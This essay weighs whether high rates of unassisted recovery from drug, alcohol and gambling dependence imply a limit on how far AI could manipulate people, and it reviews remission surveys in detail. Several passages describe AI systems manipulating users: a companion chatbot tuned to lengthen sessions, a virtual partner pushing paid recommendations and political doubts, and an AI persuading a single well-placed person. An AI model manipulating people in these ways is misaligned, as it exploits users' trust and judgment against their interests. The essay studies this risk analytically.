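# Does recovery from addiction show a limit to AI manipulation?

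## What is the argument from addiction recovery to a limit on AI manipulation?

Addiction is a pattern of drug use, gambling or other activity that a person finds hard to control and continues despite harm. Many people who develop an addiction later stop, often without treatment. This may suggest a limit on how far an artificial intelligence (AI) system much better than any human at influence could control what people do. If heroin, slot machines and online games do not keep most of the people who try them addicted, perhaps nothing could, however skilled its designer.

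Writers on AI risk have argued for years about very strong persuasion, and some mention addiction, but no published work appears to set out the whole argument from recovery to a limit on AI manipulation. The argument is therefore a reconstruction from premises held by different writers, some of whom draw the opposite conclusion.

### Persuasion, manipulation and dependence

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" for any influence that aims to change a person's beliefs or behavior. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence that the person can examine and reject. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment, for instance by playing on a known bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is one kind of manipulation, but coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options,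 is not. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adds that manipulation is often covert, so people may not realize how or why their judgment is shifting.

This can happen without anyone intending it. *Artificial Influence* (2023) defines AI persuasion as any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not the designers wanted that result. The agent may be only an optimizer, a process that searches for whatever raises a score. The same paper gives the example of Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that Microsoft first built for the Chinese market. Its developers tuned it to increase the number of conversational turns per session, and by their own count it reached 23, compared with an average of nine when people text each other.

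Dependence is a diagnosed pattern of use marked by impaired control and continued use despite harm. Compulsion is behavior that continues although the person wants to stop and has good reason to. In an essay on wireheading (direct stimulation of the brain's reward centers), Alexey Turchin and a co-author recount an extreme case that doctors published in 1986. A woman with intractable pain had electrodes in her brain and a dial to control them, and she discovered that the current also produced erotic sensations. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and wore an ulcer into the fingertip that turned the dial. At times she begged her relatives to limit her access to the device, but each time she soon demanded it back.

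A person is in remission when they no longer meet the diagnostic criteria for a disorder, usually for at least a year. Remission is unassisted if it happens without formal treatment or a mutual-help group. Remission does not imply abstinence or a permanent cure. Stanford University (2025), reporting on its own medical researchers, notes that recovery takes time and that the brain may never fully return to its earlier state.

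### The argument in premises

1. Drugs, gambling machines and games are among the strongest influences on behavior that anyone has found.
2. Most people exposed to them never become dependent.
3. Many of those who do become dependent later stop, often without help.
4. Human behavior therefore resists capture, meaning control by an outside optimizer against a person's own considered interests.
5. A better optimizer, such as a highly capable AI system, will meet the same resistance.

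If all five hold, even a superhuman manipulator could capture only a minority of people, and most of those only for a time.

There is a fair case for the first premise. People have looked for ways to stimulate the brain's reward system since they first had alcohol, and Turchin and his co-author count thousands of known psychoactive drugs by the start of this century. *The age of superstimuli* (2018), a blog essay, groups apps with slot machines because both use varying rewards to bring people back. But the premise leaves out influences that may be stronger, such as parents, spouses and religions, which shape more of a life than most drugs do. *Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum essay, suggests that friends and partners probably change people's views far more than media campaigns do, though good data are scarce. An AI companion may resemble a spouse more than a drug, and if relationships are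 the strongest influences, recovery from heroin is evidence about the wrong kind of influence.

On the second premise, Turchin and his co-author observe that millions of people play computer games and only a few come to harm, and that most people never try hard drugs, although they know of them and could get them. This second fact is weaker support than it looks, because people who avoid heroin for its reputation show that warnings work, not that they could take the drug and keep control. Such warnings don't protect people from a product that looks harmless. The third premise, on recovery, rests on surveys of people who were once dependent, and the share who stop varies a good deal by substance and study method.

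The fourth premise is an inference with some independent support from evolution. According to *Risks from AI persuasion*, ancestral humans were probably under strong selection to manipulate others and to avoid being manipulated themselves, so an untrusted party should have few easy ways to change what someone does in a short encounter. This reasoning applies well to a stranger's sales talk but much less well to months of daily conversation with a trusted companion, a limit acknowledged in the essay. Some of the resistance may also come from society rather than the individual. Turchin and his co-author write that society copes with addictions because they either spread slowly enough for countermeasures to develop or affect only a small part of the population.

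The closest published claim to the fifth premise is a prediction by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest, because they think human persuaders are already close to the limit of what is possible. They do not argue from addiction. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that events are already falsifying the prediction. It cites suicides linked to chatbots and an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates. The debate result is inconclusive because the prediction concerns acts against self-interest, and people give up nothing by changing their minds in a debate. The suicides are more relevant, but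 a handful of cases cannot show whether AI persuades people to act against their own interests more effectively than a determined human would.

### Four measures of capture

Much of the disagreement comes from shifting between different meanings of "capture". It helps to measure separately how many people an optimizer captures, how much of their behavior it controls, how long the control lasts, and whether the manipulator can choose what the captured people do. An optimizer can score low on one of these measures and high on another.

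The woman with the electrodes is a case of very deep capture, but it reached only one person. Nobody chose what she did, and nobody gained from it. A successful fraud is nearly the opposite, because the fraudster picks the act in advance and the victim behaves normally except for making one bank transfer. The influence may be over in a week, and a survey of remission would not count the victim.

A limit on how many people an AI system can manipulate is reassuring only if the system needs to manipulate many. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post, reports a sceptic's view close to the fourth premise, that people adapt to new exploits and society pushes back. The post responds that an AI system might need to win over very few people if one of them ran an AI company. A product that captured one person in a thousand would look mild in any survey, but population averages give little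 guidance on whether it could capture a particular person.

How long people stay captured also doesn't determine, by itself, how many are captured at once. If a share *i* of free people become captured each year, and a share *r* of captured people get free (the exit rate), the captured share of the population settles at *i*/(*i* + *r*), where the two flows balance. With invented figures of 1% for *i* and 10% for *r*, that is about 9%. If *i* rises to 10% and the exit rate stays the same, it is 50%. The half-life of dependence, the time by which half of those who became dependent have remitted, is about six and a half years in both cases. High rates of recovery therefore don't limit how many people are captured at any one time, unless something also limits how many become captured.

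Lasting control also does not require a lasting effect. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that a persuader need not convince people permanently in one go, as long as they trust the persuader above other sources and come back before the effect wears off. A daily habit would do this, and the user might never meet the criteria for any disorder.

Evidence from addiction is least informative about the fourth measure, the manipulator's choice of what people do. Heroin makes a person want heroin. A dealer can use that craving to get money or favors, but the drug gives him no way to decide how the customer votes. A system that talks can use the attachment it has created to support almost any request. *Artificial Influence* imagines a virtual romantic partner that recommends a restaurant that paid for the mention and, after a televised debate, steers the conversation toward doubts about one of the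 candidates. Even authors who worry about addiction as a catastrophe tend to leave this measure out. Turchin and his co-author hold that a "super-drug" would endanger civilization only if it acted worldwide, for a human lifetime, and on a large part of the population. They do not require that anyone be able to direct the users, because a population that neglects work and children is already the disaster they worry about, but that neglect would not be enough for a manipulator with a goal.

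### The opposing view: stimuli found by search

The main objection to the fifth premise has circulated among writers on AI risk since at least 2007. Human desires evolved in a world with a limited range of foods, faces and rewards. *The age of superstimuli* uses "superstimulus" to mean a much-amplified version of something people evolved to respond to. Companies search for superstimuli by varying a recipe or a game, keeping the version that sells, and varying it again. A small advantage over rivals can win many customers, so the search does not stop when the product begins to do harm. Evolution did not prepare people for what this search finds, and the search so far has been weak. Designers have tried a modest number of variants, mostly on crowds rather than individuals, and they were looking for profit, which falls when a customer dies or loses the income to pay. On this view, the low rates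 of dependence on existing products reflect how poor the search has been and are little evidence of where human resistance ends.

AI would strengthen the search. *Artificial Influence* notes that a system can generate many candidate replies and send the one it predicts will persuade best. A system can also adjust to one person in real time, which is why Mishra (2025) describes AI companions as personalized superstimuli in *Irresistible by Design*. Feedback is also cheap. *Risks from AI persuasion* estimates that $100 million would pay human testers for about 30 million ten-minute conversations with a system in training.

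The objection is compatible with the evolutionary case for resistance. Ancestral humans encountered many liars but no heroin, so people could be hard to persuade and still easy to addict. But the objection lacks evidence that stronger search produces much wider or longer capture. *Machine Love* (2023) offers a simulation in which artificial agents with a hierarchy of needs prefer engineered sources of belonging that attract them more and satisfy them more slowly. The researchers built the agents to follow attraction, however, so the result illustrates the worry without testing it on people. The American opioid crisis is a real case of a stronger product. Turchin and his co-author attribute part of the rise in deaths from heroin and synthetic opioids, from thousands a year in the 2000s to tens of thousands in the 2010s, to more effective opioids. But overdose deaths reflect how poisonous a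 supply is at least as much as how addictive it is. A more useful study would compare older and newer versions of the same kind of product, to see whether more of the people who try the newer one become dependent and whether fewer of them quit.

### Chatbots and drug cartels

*Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis*, a Psychiatric Times commentary from September 2025, uses the second and third premises together to argue that AI is more dangerous than drugs. It says that drug cartels have an excellent business because a customer hooked young may stay for life, but that they will never rule the world because only a small percentage of people become addicted, many of those eventually recover, and the trade is illegal. It argues that AI companies escape all of these limits because children begin with help on their homework, more than a billion people took up chatbots within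 three years, and the product is legal.

The points about reach and legality are sound. They bear on how many people a chatbot could affect, and they weaken the second premise, because the fear and stigma that keep most people away from heroin do not apply to a chatbot used for homework. The commentary is much less convincing on duration. It calls dependence on chatbots "probably lifelong" and difficult to cure but offers no data. It acknowledges elsewhere that very few systematic studies of chatbots' psychiatric effects exist, since the product had been in wide use for only three years, which is too short for anyone to have observed a lifelong course. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, found users describing strategies for recovery, some of which seemed to suit one type of chatbot addiction better than another. People who post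 about quitting are self-selected, so the study cannot show how many dependent users quit, but it is evidence against the idea that nobody does.

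## How many people recover from drug and alcohol dependence without help?

Research on drug addiction has had the same self-selection problem as posts about quitting chatbots. The psychologist Gene Heyman (2013), in *Addiction and Choice*, recounts that until the mid-1970s nearly every study of addicts followed people in treatment, many of them men with long arrest records who had gone through detoxification in American prison hospitals. These patients usually relapsed. Later researchers looked for former users outside clinics and found people who had quit after a few years without treatment. Neither kind of sample shows what share of dependent people stop. To measure that, researchers have to interview a random sample of the population, identify everyone who was ever dependent, and count how many still are.

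Many of the best-known recovery figures come from one such survey, the National Epidemiologic Survey on Alcohol and Related Conditions (NESARC). The US National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism ran it in 2001 and 2002, with a second wave in 2004 and 2005. In the first wave, interviewers visited homes across the country and questioned one randomly chosen adult in each. They interviewed 43,093 people, and the response rate was 81%. They counted a person as dependent on a substance if at least three of seven signs had occurred at around the same time: tolerance, withdrawal, a persistent wish or failed attempts to cut down, a lot of time spent using or recovering, giving up other activities, using more than intended, and carrying on despite physical or psychological harm. The threshold was low enough that a student who spent a few months drinking more than planned, needing more to feel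 the effect and trying to cut down could have met it.

### From first use to dependence

*Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence* (2011), by Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues, uses both waves of NESARC to estimate the share of each drug's users who become dependent at some time in their lives. It covers 28,907 people who had drunk alcohol, 15,918 who had used nicotine, 7,389 who had used cannabis and 2,259 who had used cocaine. Drug Policy Facts, a reference website, quotes its estimates as 67.5% for nicotine, 22.7% for alcohol, 20.9% for cocaine and 8.9% for cannabis.

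The second premise of the argument from recovery, that most people exposed to these drugs never become dependent, therefore holds for three of the four drugs but fails for nicotine. Nicotine is also the easiest of the four to use during an ordinary day. Heyman points out that people can smoke while driving and that a morning cigarette draws less disapproval than a morning drink. An AI product on a phone would be at least as easy to reach. The cocaine figure describes people who chose to try cocaine, and they may differ a good deal from those who never would.

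Drugs also differ in how quickly users become dependent. Ten years after first use, 14.8% of cocaine users had become dependent, which is most of those who ever would. For nicotine the figure was 15.6%, which is less than a quarter of those who ever would. Low rates of dependence in the first few years of a new product, such as a chatbot, would therefore be weak evidence that it is safe.

### Half-lives and yearly exit rates

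In a companion paper, *Probability and predictors of remission from life-time nicotine, alcohol, cannabis or cocaine dependence* (2011), Lopez-Quintero and colleagues turned to the people who had become dependent and estimated how long it took them to remit. Respondents had given the ages at which their symptoms began and ended, and from these the researchers built a curve for each drug. They then shared the data with Heyman, who fitted a simple equation to the curves in *Quitting Drugs* (2013):

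R(Y) = A(1 − e^(−rY))

Here R(Y) is the share of people in remission Y years after dependence began, A is the share who will ever remit, and r is the rate at which they do so. The equation assumes that the chance of remitting in any year doesn't depend on how long a person has been dependent. Heyman's best fit was A = 0.98 and r = 0.17 for cocaine, 0.94 and 0.13 for cannabis, and 0.95 and 0.05 for alcohol. For cigarettes, the best fit had an impossible 138% of smokers eventually quitting. With A fixed at 100%, r was 0.024, and the fit was still good except among the very old, who quit faster than the equation predicts. Heyman suggests that some of them may have been in hospital and unable to smoke.

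A half-life implies a yearly exit rate. If a share *p* of those still dependent leave each year, then (1 − *p*)^h of the original group remain after *h* years. When *h* is the half-life, that fraction is one half, so *p* = 1 − 2^(−1/h). A half-life of four years means that about 16% of the remaining cases end each year.

| Drug | Cases in the sample | Half-life (Heyman) | Yearly exit rate | Will ever remit (Lopez-Quintero and colleagues) |
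|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | 408 | 4 years | 16% | 99.2% |
| Cannabis | 530 | 6 years | 11% | 97.2% |
| Alcohol | 4,781 | 16 years | 4% | 90.6% |
| Nicotine | 6,937 | 30 years | 2% | 83.7% |

Lopez-Quintero and colleagues themselves put the half-lives at about 5, 6, 14 and 26 years, so the figures are accurate only to within a few years.

Differences in exit rates between drugs greatly affect how many people are dependent at once. If 1% of the people free of a drug became dependent on it each year, the dependent share of the population would level off at about 6% with cocaine's exit rate, about 19% with alcohol's and about 30% with nicotine's. The data on all four drugs support the claim that most dependent people eventually stop, but for the drugs with the slowest exit rates this can take much of an adult life. The exit rate depends heavily on the product and its setting, which counts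 against treating it as a fixed property of human beings. Heyman thinks easy availability is the simplest explanation for why people take so much longer to stop being dependent on the two legal drugs.

Heyman goes further and argues from the shape of the curves that people who quit early and people who never seem to quit belong to a single distribution, with no separate group of compulsive addicts. The natural test is to count the people who stay dependent for decades, since a constant exit rate predicts how many there should be.

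The prediction fits the data for alcohol. With a half-life of 16 years, about 14% of people should still be dependent after 45 years, or at around age 65, since dependence typically starts at around 20. Heyman reports that more than 15% of alcoholics were still drinking heavily well into their sixties. A low exit rate therefore produces many long cases, even if nobody is beyond recovery.

More cases of dependence on illegal drugs are long-lasting than a constant half-life would predict. A four-year half-life would leave about 2% of cocaine cases after 23 years, but Heyman reports 5%. For cannabis, a six-year half-life would leave under 2% after 36 years. He reports 5% at that point in *Quitting Drugs*, and about 8% well into their fifties in *Addiction and Choice*. His fitted equations come closer, predicting 4% for cocaine and 7% for cannabis, but only because their ceilings fall short of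 100%. A ceiling of 94% means that 6% of people have no chance of remitting, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no such group exists. The numbers are too small to establish whether it does. Five percent of 408 cocaine cases is about 20 people, and few respondents had become dependent long enough ago to provide evidence about the third decade.

Another reason to treat the constant rate as a rough average is that some groups recover much faster than others. In Heyman's breakdown of the cocaine data, half of white respondents were in remission after about three years and half of Black respondents after about eight, a gap that other researchers could explain by marriage and schooling. People who are more likely to recover tend to do so first, so the recovery rate among those still dependent should fall over time, but Heyman found almost no decline. Either something offsets the effect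 or the data are too noisy to show it. The yearly figures for cocaine do scatter widely once most people have quit.

The half-life indicates how long dependence typically lasts, while the number of people who stay dependent for decades gives a minimum estimate of how many an AI optimizing to capture people might hold that long. For cocaine, these data put that minimum at about one in twenty of those who become dependent, or roughly one in a hundred of those who ever try it.

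### Recovery from alcohol dependence without treatment

None of these curves separates treated from untreated people. Dawson, Grant and colleagues (2006) separated them for alcohol dependence in *Recovery From DSM–IV Alcohol Dependence*, using the first wave of NESARC. They took the 4,422 respondents whose dependence had begun more than a year before the interview and sorted them by their drinking in the past year.

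A quarter (25.0%) were still dependent. Another 27.3% were in partial remission, meaning they no longer met the criteria but still had at least one symptom of alcohol abuse or dependence. A further 11.8% had no symptoms but drank at levels that put them at risk of relapse. The remaining 35.9% counted as fully recovered because they either abstained (18.2%) or drank at low-risk levels (17.7%). Low risk meant at most 14 drinks a week and never five or more in a day for men, and at most seven a week and never four or more in a day for women.

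Only 25.5% of the whole group had ever sought help, from a list of 13 sources that ran from outpatient clinics to Alcoholics Anonymous. The share was 49.3% among abstainers but only 15.1% among low-risk drinkers. Abstainers were 18.2% of all past cases, and 50.7% of them had never sought help, or 9.2% of all past cases. Low-risk drinkers were 17.7% of all past cases, and 84.9% of them had never sought help, or 15.0% of the total. Together, a little over 24% of past cases recovered without help, close to the 24.4% that Dawson and colleagues give.

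So about one person in four who had been dependent on alcohol had fully recovered without help. The common statement that most people recover unaided has two meanings, both of which depend on what counts as recovery, so it doesn't necessarily contradict this figure. The figures below apply the same arithmetic to Dawson and colleagues' other categories.

| What counts as recovery | Share of all past cases | Recovered and never treated | Untreated share of the recovered |
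|---|---|---|---|
| No longer dependent | 75.0% | 57% | 76% |
| No symptoms in the past year | 47.7% | 35% | 73% |
| No symptoms, and abstinent or drinking at low risk | 35.9% | 24.4% | 68% |
| The same, with dependence over for at least five years | 29.6% | 20.6% | 70% |
| Abstinent | 18.2% | 9% | 51% |

Under every definition of recovery, most people who recover do so without treatment, though the majority is narrow if recovery means abstinence. The share of all dependent people who recover without treatment exceeds half only under the loosest definition, which includes people who still have drinking problems. That definition is defensible for the question of capture, because a person who has dropped from four symptoms to two has regained some control, and an optimizer that depended on heavy use would have become less effective. But that person is still not free of alcohol's influence.

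The definition changes the timing just as much. Among people whose dependence had begun five to nine years earlier, only 25.2% were still dependent, which suggests a half-life well under ten years rather than the 14 to 16 years of the remission curves. Both results come from the same survey, so the curves probably reflect a stricter test of remission. They put remission at 49% after 15 years, close to the 54.8% of Dawson and colleagues' respondents who had no symptoms 10 to 19 years after onset. If so, most people stop being dependent on alcohol within a decade but take much longer to become free of symptoms. Low-risk drinking or abstinence was even less common, at 6.0% in the first five years and 61.0% after 20 years or more.

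The "never treated" group is also mixed. *NESARC Findings on Alcohol Abuse and Dependence*, an overview of the survey, distinguishes people who recovered by themselves from those who tried to get treatment and failed, and from those who had a kind of help that was not on the list. The treated group is mixed too, because the interviewers asked whether people had ever sought help, not whether they had done so before they recovered. A man who attended two meetings at 25 and quit drinking on his own at 40 would count as treated.

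Remission had also become slower. A similar national survey in 1991 and 1992 found that 57.1% of people still had alcohol abuse or dependence in the first five years after onset, compared with 74.0% ten years later. Dawson and colleagues found that changes in the age of onset and in how common alcohol abuse was were too small to explain the shift. They speculate that remission slowed because people were starting jobs, marrying and having children later. If so, the remission rate for the same drug can change considerably within a decade without any change to the drug.

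### Results from other surveys

Heyman calculated remission from illegal drug problems in four national surveys as the share of people ever diagnosed who no longer had a diagnosis. The earliest survey, from 1980 to 1984, gave 57%. It counted people as in remission only if they had no symptoms, and it included drug abuse short of dependence. Three later surveys, including NESARC, required only that people have fewer than three symptoms of dependence, and gave 76%, 83% and 81%. The change in the remission rule would produce an increase of about this size.

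The number of those people who stopped without help is less certain than Heyman suggests. His main evidence is that only 16% of currently dependent drug users in NESARC were in treatment. But a person who stays dependent for six years has many chances to enter treatment, so the share ever treated must be higher than the share in treatment at any one time, as Heyman acknowledges. He infers that most remitted without treatment. This is likely, but he had no figure comparable to Dawson and colleagues' 24.4%.

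The closest estimate for drugs and alcohol together comes from the National Recovery Study, reported in *Prevalence, Pathways, and Predictors of Recovery from Drug and Alcohol Problems* (Kelly, Bergman and colleagues, 2017). Researchers invited 39,809 American adults to take part, and 63.4% responded. They asked whether people used to have a problem with alcohol or drugs but no longer did, and about 9.1% of adults said yes. Of these, 53.9% had used some form of help, most often a mutual-help group (45.1%) or formal treatment (27.6%). The other 46% or so had resolved the problem without help.

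That is well below the figure of about 68% in Dawson and colleagues' data, even though the National Recovery Study did not require anyone to have been dependent. The question probably accounts for some of the gap. People answer yes only if they think they once had a problem. Treatment encourages them to see it that way, whereas someone who drank too much at 22 and gradually cut back may never have thought of it as a problem. Drugs other than alcohol are another reason, since people whose main problem was opioids had about twice the odds of having used help as those whose main problem was alcohol. The Recovery Research Institute's *1 in 10 Americans report having resolved a significant substance use problem* adds that people who had used several substances, started before the age of 15 or been through the courts were also more likely to have had help. Unassisted recovery is therefore most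 common among the milder cases. The study cannot give a remission rate because it left out everyone who still had a problem.

The largest recent figures come from the annual survey by the US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA). In 2024, 31.7 million adults (12.2%) thought they had ever had a problem with alcohol or drugs, and 74.3% of them considered themselves recovering or recovered (SAMHSA, 2025). *Recovery from a Drug or Alcohol Use Problem* (SAMHSA, 2025) gives an average of 72.8% for 2022 to 2024. The Addiction Policy Forum, a nonprofit, reports that 22.3 million adults considered themselves recovering or recovered in the 2025 survey, compared with 23.5 million the year before.

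These percentages look similar to Dawson and colleagues' 75%, but they measure how people describe themselves. In an analysis of SAMHSA's 2018 survey, summarized by the Recovery Research Institute, 32% of people who said they were in recovery reported binge drinking in the past month, and many of them would have failed the test for low-risk drinking. The analysis also found that 60% of the people who said they were in recovery had never had treatment.

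Evidence from outside the United States is thinner but points the same way. *Is Recovery from Cannabis Dependence Possible?* (Fuller-Thomson, Jayanthikumar and colleagues, 2020) found that 72% of the 336 people with a history of cannabis dependence in a national Canadian survey were in remission. The paper also cites a systematic review in which about one in six dependent cannabis users remitted each year, somewhat more than the 11% implied by Heyman's half-life. *Assisted resolution and self-change* (Hesse, Brummer and Nielsen, 2024) reports that about one person in 20 in Britain says they have overcome a drug or alcohol problem, roughly half the American rate. This doesn't necessarily mean that British people with such problems are less likely to recover, since fewer people in Britain may have had them.

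Averages across studies are lower than most of the headline figures. Chestnut Health Systems' *Recovery/Remission of Substance Use Disorders* (2019) reports mean remission in studies since 2000 of 53.9% in community samples and 50.3% in follow-ups of treated patients. A larger gap would be expected if treated patients are much worse off, but the averages combine different definitions and lengths of follow-up. Mellor, Lancaster and Ritter's *Systematic review of untreated remission from alcohol problems* (2019) collected 124 estimates of how often people recover from alcohol problems without treatment. The estimates varied widely with definition and study design, so a single average would mean little. A safer summary is that roughly half to three-quarters of people with a past problem no longer have one at any given time, and that between two-fifths and three-quarters of those people had no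 help.

### How far the figures could be wrong

*Addiction as a brain disease revised* (Heilig, MacKillop and colleagues, 2021) makes the most thorough case against reading too much into these surveys. Heyman answered several of the same objections in 2013, when earlier critics raised them, but did not answer the potentially most serious one.

In a large American study of the genetics of alcoholism, trained interviewers assessed whether people had ever been dependent on alcohol, then assessed them again five years later. Anyone who had ever been dependent at the first interview should still have met that description at the second. Among people recruited from treatment units, about 90% of women and 95% of men kept the diagnosis, but in a community sample similar to NESARC's, only about 30% of women and 65% of men did. Heilig and colleagues conclude that the usual criteria identify a core of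 real cases but also many people whose diagnosis is unreliable, and that this unreliability accounts for some apparent remission.

By a rough calculation, this error could lower Dawson and colleagues' remission rate from 75% to about 53% in close to the worst case. About two-thirds of their past cases were men, so on these figures about 54% of the group would keep the diagnosis at a second interview. The lower rate assumes that everyone who lost the diagnosis had never been dependent and was counted among the 75% no longer dependent. The 25% still dependent would then be nearly half of the real cases. But some people lose the diagnosis because they recovered long ago and no longer remember how bad it was, and a survey that misses these real recoveries understates remission.

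Heyman's best evidence on diagnosis is a test from the early 1980s survey, in which psychiatrists and trained lay interviewers saw 325 people twice, a year apart. The first diagnosis predicted the second, as well as the use of mental health services and drinking problems among relatives. This is good evidence that the diagnoses are meaningful, but it does not rule out a large number of doubtful cases after five years. Heilig and colleagues have the stronger argument here, and doubtful diagnoses are probably the largest source of error in the alcohol figures.

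Dawson and colleagues' tables only partly support the further suggestion that mild cases account for most of the recovery. People with 20 or more lifetime symptoms were more likely to be still dependent than people with three to nine (28.6% against 16.9%). But they were also more likely to have fully recovered (51.9% against 33.7%), mostly because so many of them had given up drinking altogether. Many people with mild dependence were between the two, still with a symptom or two. The comparison overstates how well severe cases recover, because they had more treatment and had often begun earlier, and some of the worst had died before the survey. Even so, recovery was common among people who had clearly been dependent.

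Relapse casts only limited doubt on the recovery figures, at least for alcohol. Many studies call a person remitted after six to twelve months, so they count a good many people who will relapse. Chestnut Health Systems' *Addiction Recovery Without Treatment* (2019) cites research that the risk of another alcohol problem takes four to five years to fall below 15%. However, most of the 35.9% whom Dawson and colleagues classed as fully recovered (29.6 percentage points) had stopped being dependent at least five years earlier.

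For other drugs, Heyman argues that most people who quit do not soon relapse, because the share in remission rises with age and time in every survey. He found the same rise in studies that followed up treated patients at least three times. Among American soldiers who had been dependent on opiates in Vietnam, 95% were in remission a year after their return, 88% after three years and 96% after 24. Researchers checked the soldiers' answers against urine or hair samples. The soldiers had left the place where they used drugs, so they are an unusually favorable case. All of this evidence also concerns groups, and the share of a group in remission can rise steadily while many of its members relapse and quit again, as smokers often do. Heyman's reply therefore supports the estimates of how many people are dependent at one time more than the idea that a person who stops has stopped for good.

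Faulty memory affects estimates of when people recovered more than estimates of how many did. Respondents had to recall the ages at which their symptoms began and ended, sometimes decades earlier, and Dawson and colleagues warn that mistakes could distort the figures for particular intervals. Half-lives are subject to the same errors. Heyman replies that what people say about their drug use usually matches laboratory tests when they have nothing to fear. In one follow-up of the Vietnam veterans, 6% reported using opiates in the past 90 days, while hair tests found them in only 4.5%. But hair tests detect only recent drug use, so they can't confirm how many symptoms someone had in 1985. The published half-lives differ from Heyman's by a few years, which is a fair guide to how uncertain they are.

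Switching from one drug to another could inflate each drug's remission rate, since someone who gives up cocaine counts as recovered even if they now drink heavily. Heyman points out that dependence on any illegal drug drops steeply with age, which could not happen if people were only moving between illegal drugs. His argument doesn't cover a switch to alcohol or tobacco. In the Canadian cannabis survey, 72% of people with past cannabis dependence were in remission from it, and 53% were free of every substance dependence and psychiatric disorder the survey covered. Even if the other 19% had all switched drugs, and none was simply depressed or anxious, switching would explain only about a quarter of the remissions.

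The people interviewers never reached are a more serious gap. The survey of the early 1980s included prisoners, but NESARC and the other later surveys did not. Wilson Compton and colleagues estimated in 2010 that adding prisoners would raise the prevalence of drug dependence by about 25%. Heyman calculated how this would affect an 80% remission rate. If the surveys missed one addict for every four they counted, and none of the missed addicts ever quit, the rate would fall to 64%. If half of them quit, it would be 74%. The rate would fall to 20% only if the surveys missed three addicts for every one they counted and none of the missed addicts recovered. That would mean almost 20 million uncounted Americans were dependent on illegal drugs. Heyman's arithmetic is sound, and it rules out the view that widespread recovery is an illusion, but a drop of up to 16 points is not trivial.

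Deaths affect the calculation in the same way, because people who died while still dependent cannot answer a survey. For alcohol, it would take one such death for every two living cases to lower Dawson and colleagues' 75% to 50%. That many deaths is implausible in the first decade after onset but less so after 30 or 40 years, when the survey's figures are also most encouraging. Heilig and colleagues also note that close to 10% of people with alcohol dependence in NESARC never remitted. About 12.5% of adults had been dependent at some time, so that is more than 1% of adults, not counting those who died.

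Deaths matter most for opioids, which Lopez-Quintero and colleagues' remission study left out. In *Probability and predictors of remission from life-time prescription drug use disorders*, Blanco, Secades-Villa and colleagues (2013) analyzed 521 people from the same survey who had had prescription opioid problems. They projected that over 96% would remit, half within four to five years. Their sample included cases of abuse as well as dependence, and only people who were alive and living at home. Heilig and colleagues put the long-term death rate among people with opioid addiction at about 15 times that of the general population. If the ordinary risk of death for a young adult is, say, 0.15% a year, the risk for this group is about 2.25% a year, and more than a third would be dead after 20 years. A household survey misses these deaths, and long-term studies that follow heroin users from treatment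 onward also find much less recovery among the survivors. The surveys are therefore a poor basis for any claim about how many people recover from opioid addiction.

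## Do gambling and gaming problems end without treatment?

Opioids act on the brain chemically. Gambling machines and video games, like AI chatbots, affect people only through the senses, and their makers can keep changing them to make people use them longer. If people quit drugs partly because nobody can redesign a drug every week to suit its users, they should find machines and games harder to quit. Recovery from gambling and gaming problems is therefore better evidence about AI manipulation than recovery from heroin addiction. But researchers have studied far fewer cases, and they disagree about what counts as a case.

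### How makers design machines and games to hold players

A slot machine pays out after an unpredictable number of plays, which psychologists call a variable-ratio schedule. Players keep going through long losing runs because the next play could pay. In *Addiction by Design* (2012), a study of machine gambling in Las Vegas, the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll describes how the industry tracks "time on device" and adjusts payout patterns, screens and seating to increase it. Vadlin, Åslund and Nilsson (2018) note in *A longitudinal study of the individual‐ and group‐level problematic gaming* that video games, like gambling, use unpredictable rewards, sound, light and graphics. Online games are also easier to test, because a company can give two groups of players different versions and compare how long they play and how much they spend.

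Some evidence suggests that machines cause problems faster than older kinds of gambling. In *Rapid Onset of Pathological Gambling in Machine Gamblers* (2002), Robert Breen and Mark Zimmerman compared how long 44 people seeking treatment had gambled regularly before they developed a disorder. It took about one year for those who mainly played machines and about three and a half years for the rest. This comes close to the comparison of older and newer products needed to show what stronger design can do. But everyone in the sample had developed a disorder, so the study can't show whether a larger share of machine players develop one or whether their disorders last longer.

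Geudens, Bradt and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on particular video game features in *Gambling-like gaming, offline leisure, and help-seeking in problematic gaming among Flemish adolescents*. They surveyed secondary-school pupils in Flanders once a year for three years and asked about features such as loot boxes (virtual containers with random prizes), prize wheels and casino-style games. Pupils who used these features more at the start had slightly more symptoms of problematic gaming a year later, even after the researchers accounted for earlier symptoms. The features explained only about 1% of the variation in later symptoms, and the effect had disappeared after two years. Belgium treats paid loot boxes as illegal, so the pupils may have had less exposure to them than players elsewhere, although Belgian adolescents report ways around the ban.

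### The dispute over recovery from gambling

The best-known dispute about whether gambling problems end on their own is based on data from about 200 people. In *Natural recovery and treatment-seeking in pathological gambling*, Wendy Slutske (2006) used two national American surveys to study people with a lifetime history of pathological gambling, the older name for gambling disorder. There were 21 among the 2,417 people in the Gambling Impact and Behavior Study and 185 in the much larger NESARC. Between 36% and 39% had no gambling problems in the past year, though only 7% to 12% had ever sought treatment or gone to Gamblers Anonymous. About a third had recovered without either. The smaller sample adds little, since one person changes its rate by almost five percentage points. Even in the larger sample, chance could move the rate by about seven points either way.

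Having no problems at all is a stricter test of remission than the usual one, which is no longer meeting the criteria for the disorder. *Gambling-Related Problems Are Chronic and Persist for the Majority of Individuals* (Afifi, Cox and Sareen, 2006), a letter to the same journal, breaks down the NESARC cases. In the past year, 40% still met the criteria, 22% had some symptoms and 38% had none. By the usual test, 60% were in remission, compared with 75% of past alcohol dependence cases in the same survey.

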